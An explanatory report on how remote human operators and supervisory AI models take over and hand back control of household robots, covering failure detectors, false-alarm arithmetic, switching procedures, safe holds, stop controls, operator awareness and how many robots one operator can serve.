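The detector's reliability depends on both the task and the policy. When the threshold is set from only 20 runs, one unusual run can raise it enough to cause many misses. Some false-alarm rates are also very rough estimates. For example, X-VLA's overall results on the mixer task imply that only about six successful runs were left for testing.

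Calibration is likely to be harder in homes. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, point out that clutter, different lighting, new objects or a reworded instruction can make a threshold unreliable. They added runs with such changes to the data used to train and calibrate SAFE. On a real arm with the policy π0, this raised the average F1 score over nine alarm settings from 0.41 to 0.54. The F1 score combines the share of failures caught with the share of alerts that are real.

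However, a detector that called every run a failure would have scored 0.73, because more than half the runs failed. With another policy, π0-FAST, the improved detector scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for always predicting failure.

Detectors can also miss a false-alarm target by a wide margin in simulation. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) set a 5 percent target for a detector modelled on SAFE, but its false-alarm rate averaged 26.5 percent on new tasks. A much simpler monitor, which counted the steps since the robot's hand had last moved more than a centimetre, came closer, with false alarms in 7 percent of successful runs for both π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, another vision-language-action policy. It missed 12 percent of failures with OpenVLA-OFT and 48 percent with π0.5.

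### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts if failures are rare. Suppose a robot attempts 1,000 subtasks and would fail at 10 of them. A detector that catches 95 percent of failures gives 9.5 real alerts on average. If it also raises false alarms on 5 percent of the 990 successes, it adds 49.5 false alerts. Only 9.5 of the 59 alerts, or about 16 percent, are real.

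This problem can be hard to see in laboratory tests because they include so many failures. The real-robot data for SAFE had 30 successes and 30 failures per task. With that mix, 95 percent of the same detector's alerts would be correct. If 44 percent of attempts failed, as in Figure's test of Helix 2.5 in rented homes, the share would be 94 percent. As a policy improves and failures become rarer, a smaller share of the same detector's alerts will be correct.

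An alert that is right 16 percent of the time may still be worth acting on. In the glass example, the threshold for asking was 4 percent, so a takeover makes sense even though about five in six takeovers would be unnecessary. In the towel example, the threshold was 52 percent, so the robot should carry on.

If the false-alarm rate were 26.5 percent, as in RESCUE, about 262 alerts would be false for every 9.5 real ones. Only 3.5 percent of alerts would be real, too few to justify a takeover even for the glass. The calculation also leaves out the risk that operators will start to ignore alerts after many false ones.

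### Acting on an alarm in time

An accurate alarm is useless if it comes too late to act on, so *Progress Probes P²* (2026) sets two goals for a monitor: few false alarms and early detection. These goals conflict because a monitor that waits for more evidence makes fewer mistakes but leaves less time to respond.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured how much time there was to intervene. They saved the state of a simulated robot every few steps and restarted it several times from each saved point. In some restarts, the policy continued. In others, a script made the arm freeze, put down anything it appeared to be holding and back away before the policy resumed.

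OpenVLA-OFT failed in 66 runs. By a cautious estimate, only 14 of these runs had a saved point from which continuing had at least an even chance of success. With the scripted recovery as a second option, the number rose to 34. The last such point typically came around step 64 of 220, but the monitor that counted steps without progress raised its alarm at step 133 on average.

The study also calculated whether stopping the robot and starting again would save time overall. OpenVLA-OFT had about 0.16 failures for every success. Immediately stopping a run that was going to fail would save about 0.23 of the time a restart takes, while a false alarm would waste 1.1 to 1.3 times as long as a restart. Multiplying 0.16 by 0.23 and dividing by the time lost to a false alarm gives the share of successful runs that can be interrupted before the losses outweigh the savings. That share is about 3 percent,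 even for a detector that catches every failure immediately. For π0.5, it was 2.0 to 2.4 percent.

These limits are probably too strict for a household service. The study weighted a restart ten times as heavily as a typical successful run, whereas Weave's corrections take only seconds. Every failure in the simulation was a robot running out of time, so the calculation leaves out damage such as broken glasses. A person can also do much more than a fixed script. But a provider could apply the same method to its own records to check whether its alarms lead to helpful takeovers.

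### A model of switching authority

The threshold rule treats each decision separately. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) models alternating control as a sequence of decisions, with a penalty for every switch. The person incurs a penalty h for attempting a takeover, which could represent the attention it requires, and the machine incurs a penalty a for requesting a handoff. The person's propensity to intervene, r, is the probability that an override goes ahead when the machine has not requested one.

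Suppose the machine has control. Let D be the expected future saving if the person had control instead. The model then compares three outcomes:

| Outcome | Expected cost relative to keeping autonomy |
|---|---|
| Keep autonomy | 0 |
| Human override | h − rD |
| Agreed handoff | h + a − D |

The best outcome is the one with the lowest cost. Banik and Hovakimyan set h to 0.3 and a to 0.2. For an attentive operator with r = 0.7, the machine should keep control if D is below 0.43. An override is best if D is between 0.43 and 0.67, and an agreed handoff is best above 0.67. With r = 0.3, an override is never best, and a handoff is worthwhile when D is above 0.5. In general, an override can be best only if r is greater than h/(h + a), which is 0.6 for these values of h and a.

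For the less attentive operator, the paper's theorem would start the handoff at D = 0.29. This appears to be a mistake, because by the model's own costs the handoff would then cost 0.5 and save only 0.29.

Banik and Hovakimyan tested the model on a simulated drone descending to a target height, with a simulated person whose r followed a preset pattern. Their method had an average total cost of 40.5, compared with 43.2 when the person always had control and 45.6 when the machine always did. A simple rule that gave the person control whenever the drone was too far from its target did worst, at 55.3. Banik and Hovakimyan attribute this to unnecessary switches, but bad timing seems a likelier explanation, because the simple rule switched only 0.92 times per run on average, against 1.8 for their method.

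Several of the model's assumptions fit a home poorly. The model assumes, for example, that the person and the machine share one set of costs. In a household service, the provider pays for the operator's time, while the household bears the loss if the robot breaks a vase, so a provider that counted only its own costs would call on the operator too rarely. The model also doesn't account for a resident telling the robot to stop.

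The drone's penalty rises smoothly with its distance from the target, but in a kitchen a few centimetres can determine whether a glass stays on the counter or falls. The simulated person can take control within a tenth of a second, whereas a real operator may be busy with another robot and needs time to understand the scene.

Estimating r would also be difficult. Banik and Hovakimyan propose counting how often the person overrides the machine when it has not asked for help. But an attentive operator has little reason to override a good policy, so the estimate would be low and the system might send needless alerts.

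The model is still useful for showing that when operators are unlikely to step in, human override is no longer a good option and safety depends on the robot asking for help. A provider whose operators each watch several robots should therefore not rely on them to notice trouble unprompted.

### When contact gives control to the machine

The machine was the safer controller in an experiment from November 2026, although most research on takeovers treats the person as safer. In *Self-Sensing Compliant Anthropomorphic Hand for Speed-Dictated Shared Force Control in Teleoperation*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested operators who could see the object they were gripping but not feel it, because they controlled a robot hand through a virtual-reality headset. Springs attached to the hand's artificial tendons stretched when a finger met an object, so the hand could detect contact without sensors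 in the fingers.

In one demonstration, an operator closed a robot hand around a fragile plastic cup. The robot hand confirmed contact at the thumb within 0.17 seconds and took control of the grip. The operator kept closing their own hand, but the robot hand did not follow, and the cup stayed intact. When the researchers turned off this automatic handover, the robot hand squashed the cup. A remote operator could hardly have reacted as fast, especially over a delayed connection.

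The springs stretch slightly even when the fingers move through empty air. To avoid false triggers, the hand takes over only if the signal rises by a set amount and the rise lasts for a minimum time.

In further trials, the operator chose the grip by closing speed, slow for a gentle grip and fast for a firm one. In 20 attempts per condition, the success rate for lifting the cup rose from 35 percent without switching to 80 percent with slow closing. For a water bottle, it rose from 45 percent to 90 percent with fast closing. Choosing the wrong speed still led to crushed cups and dropped bottles, so the operator's judgment remained important.

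Both operators belonged to the research team, and the hand used a simple force controller. The results therefore do not show that a learned policy would take over a grip equally well.

Under the threshold rule, control should move towards the machine once the fingers touch the cup, because an operator who cannot feel the cup is more likely to crush it than the force controller is. Assistron instead gives the person control of the gripper near contact, because its policy is imprecise in placing the hand. The operator may be better at choosing where to grip and the machine better at controlling how hard, so a household robot could use both.

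Control can even be divided among the fingers of one hand. In another demonstration by Wang and colleagues, the robot controlled three fingers of its hand to hold a sponge while the operator controlled the thumb and index finger to write with a pen.

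## Carrying out a takeover and a hand-back

A well-timed takeover can still go wrong. The robot may keep walking while the operator is looking around the room, or drop a glass because the operator's own hand was open when control changed. A provider needs one procedure for taking control and another for handing it back, and a safe way for the robot to wait if the connection fails partway through either.

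### How far a robot travels before anyone has control

NEO walks at 1.4 metres a second, according to the specifications in 1X's *NEO*. Suppose an alert takes 0.3 seconds to cross the network and the operator needs another 1.5 seconds to get oriented. If the robot keeps walking, it travels 1.4 × (0.3 + 1.5) = 2.52 metres before the operator starts steering it, which is far enough to cross a small kitchen.

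The 1.5 seconds is a guess. The closest measurements come from partly automated cars, which drive themselves but signal the driver to take over in situations they cannot handle. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review, measures takeover time from the signal to the driver's first conscious input. Study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72. The review calculated a mean of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers. It found no agreed figure for all situations.

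Drivers taking over a car need time to regain control after their first input. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took 3.12 seconds on average to react and another 3.89 seconds to regain control. The slowest took 21.2 seconds to regain control after reacting. The table applies these times to a walking robot and adds 0.3 seconds of network delay to each.

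| Time to get oriented | Basis | Distance at 1.4 m/s | Distance at 0.3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | Invented | 2.5 m | 0.5 m |
| 2.72 s | Driving, mean time to first input | 4.2 m | 0.9 m |
| 7.01 s | Driving, mean time to regain control | 10.2 m | 2.2 m |

A remote operator could take over more slowly than a driver. The driver already sits facing the road with the wheel within reach, while the operator may have been steering a robot in another home a moment earlier. But an operator who has been watching this robot all along could be faster than a driver who was reading. Speed is only part of a good takeover. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3* (2026) calls takeover time "informative but incomplete", because a quick input can still lead to a clumsy manoeuvre.

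*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two cars at the limits of their automation and found that the cars alerted the driver to take over only about half a second before leaving their lane.

A household robot can usually stop where it is, which a car in traffic cannot always do, so it should brake as soon as it raises an alert, without waiting for a command. At an invented braking rate of 2 metres per second squared, NEO would stop within half a metre, however long the operator took to respond. If the operator notices the trouble first, their first command should be to hold. With a 0.3-second delay, the robot would travel about 0.4 metres before it began to brake and 0.9 metres in total.

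### The takeover procedure

1. The robot stops, or slows down if a sudden stop would be dangerous, and discards any movements it has queued.
2. The provider's system alerts a particular operator and connects the robot's cameras to that operator's display.
3. The display shows the last several seconds of video, the current instruction and the robot's state, including what each hand is holding.
4. The system aligns the operator's controls with the robot's pose.
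5. The operator confirms that they are ready to take control.
6. The robot transfers control authority over its whole body at once, and the control log records the time.
7. A light or notice tells the household that a person is now steering.

*HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot-training system that follows much of this order. Two people supervise twelve robots. One person walks among the robots and presses a key on a portable keyboard when a robot is about to fail. The robot then discards its queued actions and waits. The system notifies the second person, who sits at a fixed station with a virtual-reality headset, and switches the headset to that robot's cameras. The second person takes control as soon as the headset's command stream is live.

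A live stream shows that the headset works, but not that its wearer has understood the scene. This matters less in HELP, where a trained colleague stands near the robots. In a home, the only person in the room might be a child, so operators should also have to confirm that they are ready.

Recent video matters because a single image can match several chores. Jia, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out in *I See What You Want* that a robot grasping an apple might be about to put it on a plate, put it in a basket or hand it to someone. An operator who guesses wrong could undo work that the policy had done correctly.

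### Jumps and dropped objects

Operators often steer a robot by moving a controller whose motion the robot's hand copies. If the controller is 20 cm to the right of the position matching the robot's hand when the operator takes over, the hand lurches 20 cm to the right. This failure appears in the control log as a jump in position between the policy's last command and the operator's first.

*EgoWild2Dex* (2026) prevents such jumps in two ways. The software switches control only when the operator's arm and hand poses are both within fixed tolerances of the robot's. It then measures the operator's movements from the robot's pose at takeover, so a small remaining mismatch does not move the arm.

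Another solution is to motorise the operator's controls. Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, built small copies of a robot's arms that follow the policy's commands. When the operator touches a grip, the copies loosen enough to be guided by hand, starting from the pose the policy last commanded. *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (2026) describes a similar device, which relies on fast wired connections to stay synchronised with the robot. Over the internet, delay would leave the copy several centimetres behind a moving arm, but the copy can catch up if the robot holds still before the takeover.

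On a wheeled, two-armed robot, Ai and colleagues also smoothed the takeover by shifting from the policy's command to the operator's over two seconds. This avoids a jerk, but the robot follows a blend of the two commands during the shift, and the average of two safe routes can lead to a collision. Starting the shift while the robot is holding still, instead of while the policy is moving it, avoids this problem.

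A robot can drop what it is holding at takeover if its fingers copy the operator's. For example, if the robot is holding a glass and the operator puts on the headset with an open hand, copying that hand exactly would make the robot let go. The log would record the gripper opening just after the transfer. EgoWild2Dex prevents this by keeping the robot's existing grip and adding only the changes the operator makes after takeover. To release the glass, the operator has to close and reopen their hand, or make a similar movement.

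### Two controllers, or none

If the operator takes over the arms while the policy still drives the wheels, the robot may roll away from a cupboard as the operator reaches into it, or jerk back and forth between competing commands. On Ai and colleagues' wheeled robot, touching either grip gives the operator control of both arms, the grippers, the torso and the base together. The policy then cannot move any of them, even if the operator moves only one part and leaves the rest still.

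The simplest safeguard is a single switch on the robot that lets through commands from only one source at a time. In *TEAR* (Zhang, Liu and Li, 2026), the switch is a number, m, which is 0 when the operator has control and 1 when the policy does. NEO's switch would need at least three settings, because 1X advertises that owners can also pilot the robot from anywhere in the world with an app and a virtual-reality device.

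The opposite failure leaves the robot without a controller. This can happen if the operator gives up control before the policy has a new plan, or if the connection drops. The robot may stand still with no alert on anyone's screen, or keep following its last command. A safe hold prevents the robot from continuing with that command, but the robot also has to raise an alert.

The operator and the software can also have different records of who is in control. Suppose the operator's console sends a "switch" command and the robot switches to operator control, but its reply gets lost. The console resends the command, and the robot switches back to the policy. The operator still thinks they are steering, but their movements have no effect, and nobody may notice if those movements happen to match the policy's. In the reverse case, the operator has control but thinks the policy does, so they wait for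 it to correct a mistake while the robot waits for their input.

A message that names the new controller, such as "operator has control", is safer because repeating it changes nothing. The operator's display should show what the robot reports, not what the console last requested. An operator concentrating on the camera picture may still miss the display, as some of Liang and colleagues' participants missed the notices. A sound or a vibration in the controls could help.

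### The hand-back procedure

Before returning control, the operator should put the robot in a stable pose, with its feet or wheels clear of obstacles, and make sure it is either holding its object securely or holding nothing. The target should be in view and within reach, in an arrangement the policy has handled before. The operator then restates the instruction, hands back control and keeps watching, ready to take over again.

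If a robot still has actions queued from before the takeover when it regains control, it reaches towards where the object used to be. The policy Xiaomi-Robotics-1, for example, plans 16 actions at a time and carries out 20 per second, so each plan covers 0.8 seconds of movement. At half a metre a second, a full queue could move the hand 40 cm. Ai and colleagues' single-arm robot therefore discards its plans at both takeover and release, and holds still until it receives a new plan based on the corrected scene.

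The operators hand back control by letting go of the grip. A short delay, 0.3 or 0.5 seconds depending on the robot, prevents a brief loss of contact from triggering a hand-back. But if the touch sensor disconnects while the operator is using no other control, the system treats that as letting go, and the policy would resume mid-correction. In a home, a sensor failure should put the robot into a safe hold, and a hand-back should require a deliberate command.

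The instruction needs restating because the operator may have changed the situation. If the policy was tidying a table and the operator has already put the cup in the sink, the old instruction could send the robot back for it. Jia and colleagues trained a model, VIM, to suggest the new instruction. VIM takes four frames per camera from the operator's session and a list of completed steps, then generates a description of the current action and its goal. If the description is right, the operator approves it and the policy continues from there.

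In five tasks on a real robot arm, VIM reduced the time people spent steering by 34.6 percent compared with GPT-4o and by 39.8 percent compared with GPT-5.6 Luna. It took about 0.7 seconds per suggestion, while the other models took 1.9 to 3.5 seconds. Each model had only five trials per task, and VIM was compared only with other models that had to guess the goal. An operator who spoke the instruction might save as much time.

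A policy can also fail because the operator leaves the robot in a position that never occurred in training, such as an unusual grip on a pan or a camera angle that hides the handle. The robot then pauses, searches for the object or picks up the wrong one. The watch period, which is meant to catch these failures, should last at least until the policy completes the step that caused the takeover, since a robot can move smoothly for several seconds before it reaches the difficult part.

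### RoboHarness-Zero: a model as the operator

The operator in a takeover can be an AI model. In *Body and Soul*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built RoboHarness-Zero, in which a vision-language model (an AI model that takes both images and text as input) supervises a robot policy. The supervisor, usually GPT-6 Astra, receives three camera views, the robot's pose and the commands since its last check. The system is useful to study because its rules for taking over and handing back are explicit.

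The supervisor normally checks the Xiaomi-Robotics-1 policy's progress every eight seconds of simulated motion. If the robot is stuck or has chosen the wrong object, the supervisor first rewords the instruction. The supervisor can take over after two failed physical attempts at the same step, or sooner if the robot drops something, moves unsafely or grasps the wrong object.

Each takeover has a time limit of one and a half times the policy's usual duration for that skill, or 25 seconds if that duration hasn't been measured. It ends early after 7.5 seconds without progress. If the robot is already carrying a securely held object to its destination, the supervisor can get extensions of up to 2.5 seconds each, to a maximum of ten seconds.

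To hand back control, the supervisor moves the robot so that the target is visible and within reach, keeps any held object in the gripper, restates the instruction for the current step and checks progress soon afterward. In one example, the robot was told to pick up a tool for peeling a cucumber and put it on a cutting board. The policy picked up a knife, and did so again after the supervisor described the peeler by its green handle. The supervisor then guided the gripper to the peeler and returned control, and the policy finished the job.

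Shen and colleagues ran the Xiaomi-Robotics-1 policy in 200 simulated scenes with and without the supervisor. Success rose from 57.5 percent without it to 70.5 percent with it. The supervised robot succeeded in 104 of the 115 scenes where the policy alone had succeeded, and in 37 of the 85 where it had failed. In 22 of those 37 scenes, the policy made every movement itself. The other 15 involved a takeover. When software repeated the original instruction at regular intervals instead, the robot succeeded in only three of those 15 scenes, so most of the takeovers probably helped.

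Takeovers still failed more often than they succeeded. The robot completed the task in 20 of the 65 scenes with a takeover, compared with 19 of the 31 in which the supervisor only reworded the instruction. The success rate was lower partly because takeovers usually followed harder problems. Takeovers also occurred in nine of the 11 scenes where the supervised robot failed but the policy alone had succeeded. In three of the 11, a corrective grasp missed and the takeover software then kept the gripper closed, so the robot could not try again. In two others, the first takeover used about half the time available for the task. However, the robot also failed in all 11 scenes when the software only repeated the instruction, so chance may account for some of these losses.

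Shen and colleagues also traced 35 first interventions that came straight after a recorded error. The robot later completed the affected step in 20 cases and failed in 13, and the outcome was unclear in two. In six of the 13 failures, safety rules blocked a retry or a handoff. In five, the policy could not find or select its target after the hand-back, and in two, the robot never recovered a dropped object. Putting the target in view was therefore not always enough for the policy to continue.

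The study gives a useful formula for whether supervision is worthwhile. Let b be the policy's success rate alone, s the share of its failures that supervision rescues, and r the share of its successes that survive supervision. The supervised robot succeeds at a rate of br + (1 − b)s, which is at least as good as the policy alone when:

r ≥ 1 − s(1 − b)/b

If a robot's policy succeeds 57.5 percent of the time alone (b = 0.575) and supervision rescues 43.5 percent of its failures (s = 0.435), supervision raises the overall success rate as long as it preserves at least 68 percent of the policy's successes. It preserved 90 percent. For a policy that already succeeds 95 percent of the time, the minimum rises to about 98 percent. The same calculation applies to human operators. As a policy improves, a provider can tolerate fewer takeovers that spoil work the robot would have finished alone.

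The same rules raised the success rates of four other policies by 8 to 10 percentage points each in 50 scenes, and the policies lost only one of their 59 original successes. But every test took place in simulation, where waiting does little harm. Waiting for the supervisor's replies took up 87 percent of the running time, and in a real kitchen a pan would keep heating during those pauses.

### Safe hold when the connection drops

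The robot has to detect a lost connection by itself, because no one can send it a warning. In TEAR's real-robot tests, the robot ignores any operator command more than half a second old, and the arm holds the last position it received. A walking robot needs a different rule, because its commands may be speeds instead of positions, and repeating the last one would keep it moving. The safe hold has to set the speed to zero. Even then, a robot at NEO's walking speed would cover 0.7 metres in the half second before it detected the loss.

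A standing robot like NEO needs power to hold still, and would fall over if its power were cut. 1X's learned controller runs 100 times a second to keep NEO Gamma, an earlier version of the robot, balanced while it walks, squats and sits. NEO weighs 66 pounds (about 30 kg). If its centre of mass dropped by 0.7 metres, the fall would release about 206 joules, seven times the energy of its motion at walking speed. Its soft covering would reduce the harm, but it could still fall on a toddler or a glass table.

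Cutting power can also loosen a grip or let an arm sag. That may not matter with a towel, but with a hot pan it could cause a burn or a fire. NEO is not supposed to handle very hot things, but a provider whose robot does should keep its balance, grip and arm support working during a safe hold. Cutting power makes more sense for a light arm on a fixed base, or when the motors are out of control.

A robot that loses its connection while holding a pan cannot hold it indefinitely. NEO's battery lasts about four hours, and a hot pan at a child's head height is dangerous well before then. After a short wait, the robot should put the object down on a surface it has already identified as safe, or ask an adult for help. A two-legged robot could then sit or squat. When the connection returns, the operator should repeat the whole takeover procedure, because their controls and the scene may have changed.

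The robot could instead let the policy finish the chore, as in TEAR. This software switches between the operator and the policy based on signs of network trouble and stalled progress. Zhang and colleagues tested it on picking up small objects and placing them on a plate, with the connection varying between good and completely lost. They ran ten trials of each method in each setting.

| Method | Success, simulation | Success, real arm | Average time for successful runs, real arm |
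|---|---|---|---|
| Operator only | 90% | 100% | 28.3 s |
| Policy only | 60% | 50% | 59.5 s |
| TEAR | 90% | 90% | 63.7 s |

On the real arm, TEAR needed the operator for only 27.4 percent of the control steps, but the test was supervised and people switched control manually four times. In a separate simulated test, the software's handoff predictor found only two of the seven handoffs an expert had made.

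The operator-only result is a good argument for the safe hold. The arm waited whenever commands stopped arriving, yet succeeded every time and took less than half as long as TEAR. The policy is also a poor substitute for an operator who took over because the policy was failing. Holding should be the default, with the policy allowed to do only a few simple things, such as setting an object down.

### The household's power to stop the robot

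People in the room may see danger before the operator does, and network delay does not affect them. Tau requires an adult to stay home for the whole visit, and anyone present can end it at any time, according to The Gadgeteer's *Tau’s $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage*. That includes guests and domestic workers. But the customer may lose the $30 fee if someone ends the visit, since refunds are at Tau's discretion. This gives people a reason to hesitate when they are unsure, even though they should stop the robot in that situation.

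Shouting may not stop the robot, because Tau keeps the robot's microphones off for privacy. The operator can talk to the household but cannot hear a reply. Waving might work if a camera is pointing at the person. The Gadgeteer's account does not mention a stop button. NEO has four microphones and takes spoken requests, so it could respond to "stop" without involving the operator, but it could miss the word in a noisy room or when a small child says it.

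A household robot should therefore have a physical stop control that works without the internet and can be reached without putting a hand near a moving arm. On a two-legged robot, the control should trigger a safe hold instead of cutting power. The stop should override both the operator and the policy, and only someone in the home should be able to cancel it. Otherwise, an operator could restart the robot without seeing a toddler behind it.

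The adult-at-home rule provides limited protection. The Gadgeteer notes that the adult does not have to supervise, so they could be upstairs when the robot knocks over a lamp. If a robot folds laundry while everyone is out, no adult is there to step in, and safety depends on the robot's own safe hold and on the operator.

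## Keeping the operator aware and setting how many robots each can watch

An operator can follow every step of the takeover procedure and still not notice a child standing beside the robot. What the operator notices depends partly on the cameras and controls, and partly on staffing decisions such as how many robots each operator serves and how long a shift lasts.

### Three levels of awareness in a kitchen

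In *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), the engineer Mica Endsley set out the standard account of situational awareness, which divides it into perception, comprehension and projection.

Suppose a robot is wiping the counter beside a hob when a child walks in. At the first level of awareness, the operator sees the child. At the second, they understand that the child is reaching for the handle of a hot pan. At the third, they anticipate that the arm's next sweep will hit the child or the pan. An operator who thinks the child wants a biscuit has reached only the first level. Another might understand that the child is reaching for the pan but not know which way the arm will move next, because the policy controls it.

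Endsley also devised a way to measure awareness, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. The experimenter freezes a simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the screens and asks the operator about the scene, then checks the answers against the simulator's record. For the kitchen, the questions might be where the child is, what the child is reaching for and what the robot's arm will touch in the next two seconds.

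A provider could test its operators this way in simulated homes and score each level separately. Wrong answers about where the child is would point to a problem with the cameras. If operators know where the child is but can't predict the collision, showing the policy's planned movement on the screen might help more than another camera. The test can't be run in a real home, where activity can't be paused, and operators who expect questions about children will look for them. Asking operators how aware they felt is easier but less reliable, because people don't know what they missed.

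### What remote work takes away

People see roughly 200 degrees of their surroundings without turning their heads. At a distance of one metre, a camera with a 60-degree field of view shows a strip only 1.15 metres wide (2 × tan 30°), so a child at the robot's elbow is outside the picture. A 90-degree lens widens the strip to 2 metres but spreads the same pixels over a larger area, which makes small objects harder to see. Tau's cameras are on its head and wrists, according to The Gadgeteer (2026). They give a good view of the hands, but they could all miss someone walking up from behind.

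An operator watching a flat image also loses the depth perception that two eyes provide, and most controls give no sense of touch, as in the earlier plastic cup experiment.

Tau keeps its robots' microphones off, so an operator would not hear a smoke alarm, a pan boiling over or a shout of "stop". The one-way speaker adds another risk, because a person asked to step aside may reply "wait, the baby's behind you" and assume that the operator heard.

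When an MIT Technology Review reporter tested Tau's cleaning service, the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026). A cleaner in the room would probably have heard the taps. Software on the robot could recognise a few sounds, such as an alarm or the word "stop", and show the operator a written alert without sending any audio.

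Some providers may blur people in the operator's view to protect privacy. KTVU reported that Tau uses unblurred faces in its training footage. An operator can still see that somebody is there when the figure is blurred, which may be enough for the first level of awareness. But heavy blurring can hide where a child is looking or what they are reaching for, and the operator needs both to reach the second level. Blurring only the face, or replacing the person with an outline that keeps their height and hands accurate, would reduce safety less.

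The operator also lacks a regular cleaner's knowledge of the household. A cleaner who comes every week knows that the toddler can open the stair gate and that the grandfather doesn't see well. An operator who takes requests from many homes may be seeing this one for the first time. A short note on the takeover display, such as "child aged 2, dog", would supply some of that knowledge.

Remote operators spend a lot of time making up for these gaps. In *"Where Am I?" Acquiring Situation Awareness Using a Remote Robot Platform*, Yanco and Drury (2004) watched people drive search robots through a test arena. On average, the drivers spent about 30 percent of their time working out where the robot was and what was around it.

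### Experiments on delay, view and controls

Even short delays make precise movement harder. In *Lag as a Determinant of Human Performance in Interactive Systems* (1993), MacKenzie and Ware asked people to point at targets with a mouse and delayed the cursor by different amounts. Movements took 64 percent longer with a delay of 225 milliseconds than with one of 8 milliseconds, and errors roughly tripled. Steering a robot arm is harder than moving a cursor, so the effect in a home could well be larger.

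People change how they work when delays are longer. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, had operators move a mechanical hand with delays of about one to three seconds. The operators made a small movement, waited to see the result, then made another. This works for a still object, such as a sock on a table, but not around a child, who will keep moving while the operator waits.

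The best public figures on delay over real connections come from companies whose remote staff help driverless vehicles. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, collected them. Average one-way delays ranged from 100 to 300 milliseconds, and one company reported a worst case of 500 milliseconds. The report cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. No federal standard limits the delay.

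At Motional, which develops driverless taxis, information took 300 milliseconds to reach the remote staff and 80 to travel back. With those delays, a robot hand moving at half a metre a second would have moved 19 cm from where the operator saw it by the time a command arrived.

A wider view also helps. In *Effects of Field of View on Performance with Head-Mounted Displays* (2000), Kevin Arthur tested headsets with fields of view of 48, 112 and 176 degrees. People walked through a simple maze more slowly with the narrower fields. They were moving their own bodies, so the result is only indirect evidence about robots.

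The choice of controls can matter even more. In *Comparing Robot Grasping Teleoperation across Desktop and Virtual Reality with ROS Reality*, Whitney, Rosen and colleagues (2017) asked 18 people to stack cups with a robot. Using a virtual-reality headset and hand controllers instead of a keyboard and monitor cut the time by about two-thirds. The headset let people look at the cups from any angle, and with the hand controllers they didn't have to translate movements into key presses.

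An operator wearing a headset can't glance at a second robot, which is a drawback for a service that relies on quick takeovers. A headset suits an operator who steers one robot for a whole visit. An operator who answers short requests from many robots might do better with a wall of screens and a headset within reach, though putting the headset on adds to the response time.

### Why watching is harder than steering

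An operator who only watches is likely to get worse at it within half an hour. Norman Mackworth showed this in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), after the Royal Air Force asked why radar operators missed submarines. His participants watched a pointer move round a blank clock face in one-second steps and pressed a key whenever it made a double jump, which happened only 12 times in half an hour. They missed about 16 percent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three. When participants alternated half-hours of watching and rest, their performance stayed close to its starting level.

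Watching also makes it harder to take over. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris had people make navigation decisions for a simulated car journey with varying amounts of help from software. When the software failed, people who had let it make every decision took longer to decide for themselves. They perceived the basic facts about as well as the others but understood them less well. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to passive processing, since a person who doesn't have to choose has less reason to work out what the information means.

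People who steer also get information through their hands. Wickens and Kessel (1979) compared people controlling a moving display with people watching an autopilot control it. Those in control noticed sooner when the system began to respond differently, partly because they could feel the change through the stick.

Reliable automation makes it harder to keep the operator aware. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave people two flight tasks to do by hand while software monitored the engines. People caught about a third of the software's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. An operator who is also handling other robots could similarly miss failures by a household robot's control policy after it has folded a hundred shirts correctly.

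Alerts reduce the need to watch only if operators respond to them. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave people a demanding task interrupted by alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were real. Most people's response rates roughly matched the percentage of alarms that were real. In the earlier example, 16 percent of alerts are right, so household operators who behaved the same way would answer about one in six. The detector catches 95 percent of failures, but only about 15 percent of failures would then get help.

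Frequent false alarms don't always lead operators to ignore alerts. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) studied real air traffic control centres where nearly half the collision alerts were false, and found no sign that controllers had begun to ignore them. Controllers were already following the aircraft on radar, so they could quickly check whether an alert was real. The recent video on the takeover display would let a household operator check alerts in a similar way, especially if the display also showed the reason for the alert.

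These experiments are old and most come from aviation or radar, but their results agree well enough to guide providers. A provider should avoid jobs that consist only of watching. Operators can instead steer a robot, or answer requests and rest in between. If someone does have to watch, half-hour turns are a sensible starting point, and occasional simulated failures would show whether that person is still paying attention.

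### Fan-out

*Fan-out* is the number of robots one person can serve. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) derives it from *neglect time* (N), which is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and *interaction time* (I), which is how long the operator then needs to spend on it.

Each robot goes through a cycle of length N + I, and takes up the operator's time for I of it. The number of such periods that fit into one cycle is:

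fan-out = (N + I)/I = N/I + 1

A Tau operator steers throughout the visit, so N is 0 and the fan-out is 1. According to Newsroom America, Tau co-founder Cornelia Weinzierl has said that the robot can already vacuum and mop without human help. If so, when two robots visit a home, the company could save money by having one operator use the first robot to wipe the kitchen while the second vacuumed. Nobody would watch the second robot unless it signaled for help.

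Robots like Weave's, which need only brief corrections, have a much higher fan-out. Suppose each robot needs one 10-second correction every 10 minutes (the frequency is invented). Then N is 590 seconds and I is 10 seconds, so the fan-out is 590/10 + 1 = 60.

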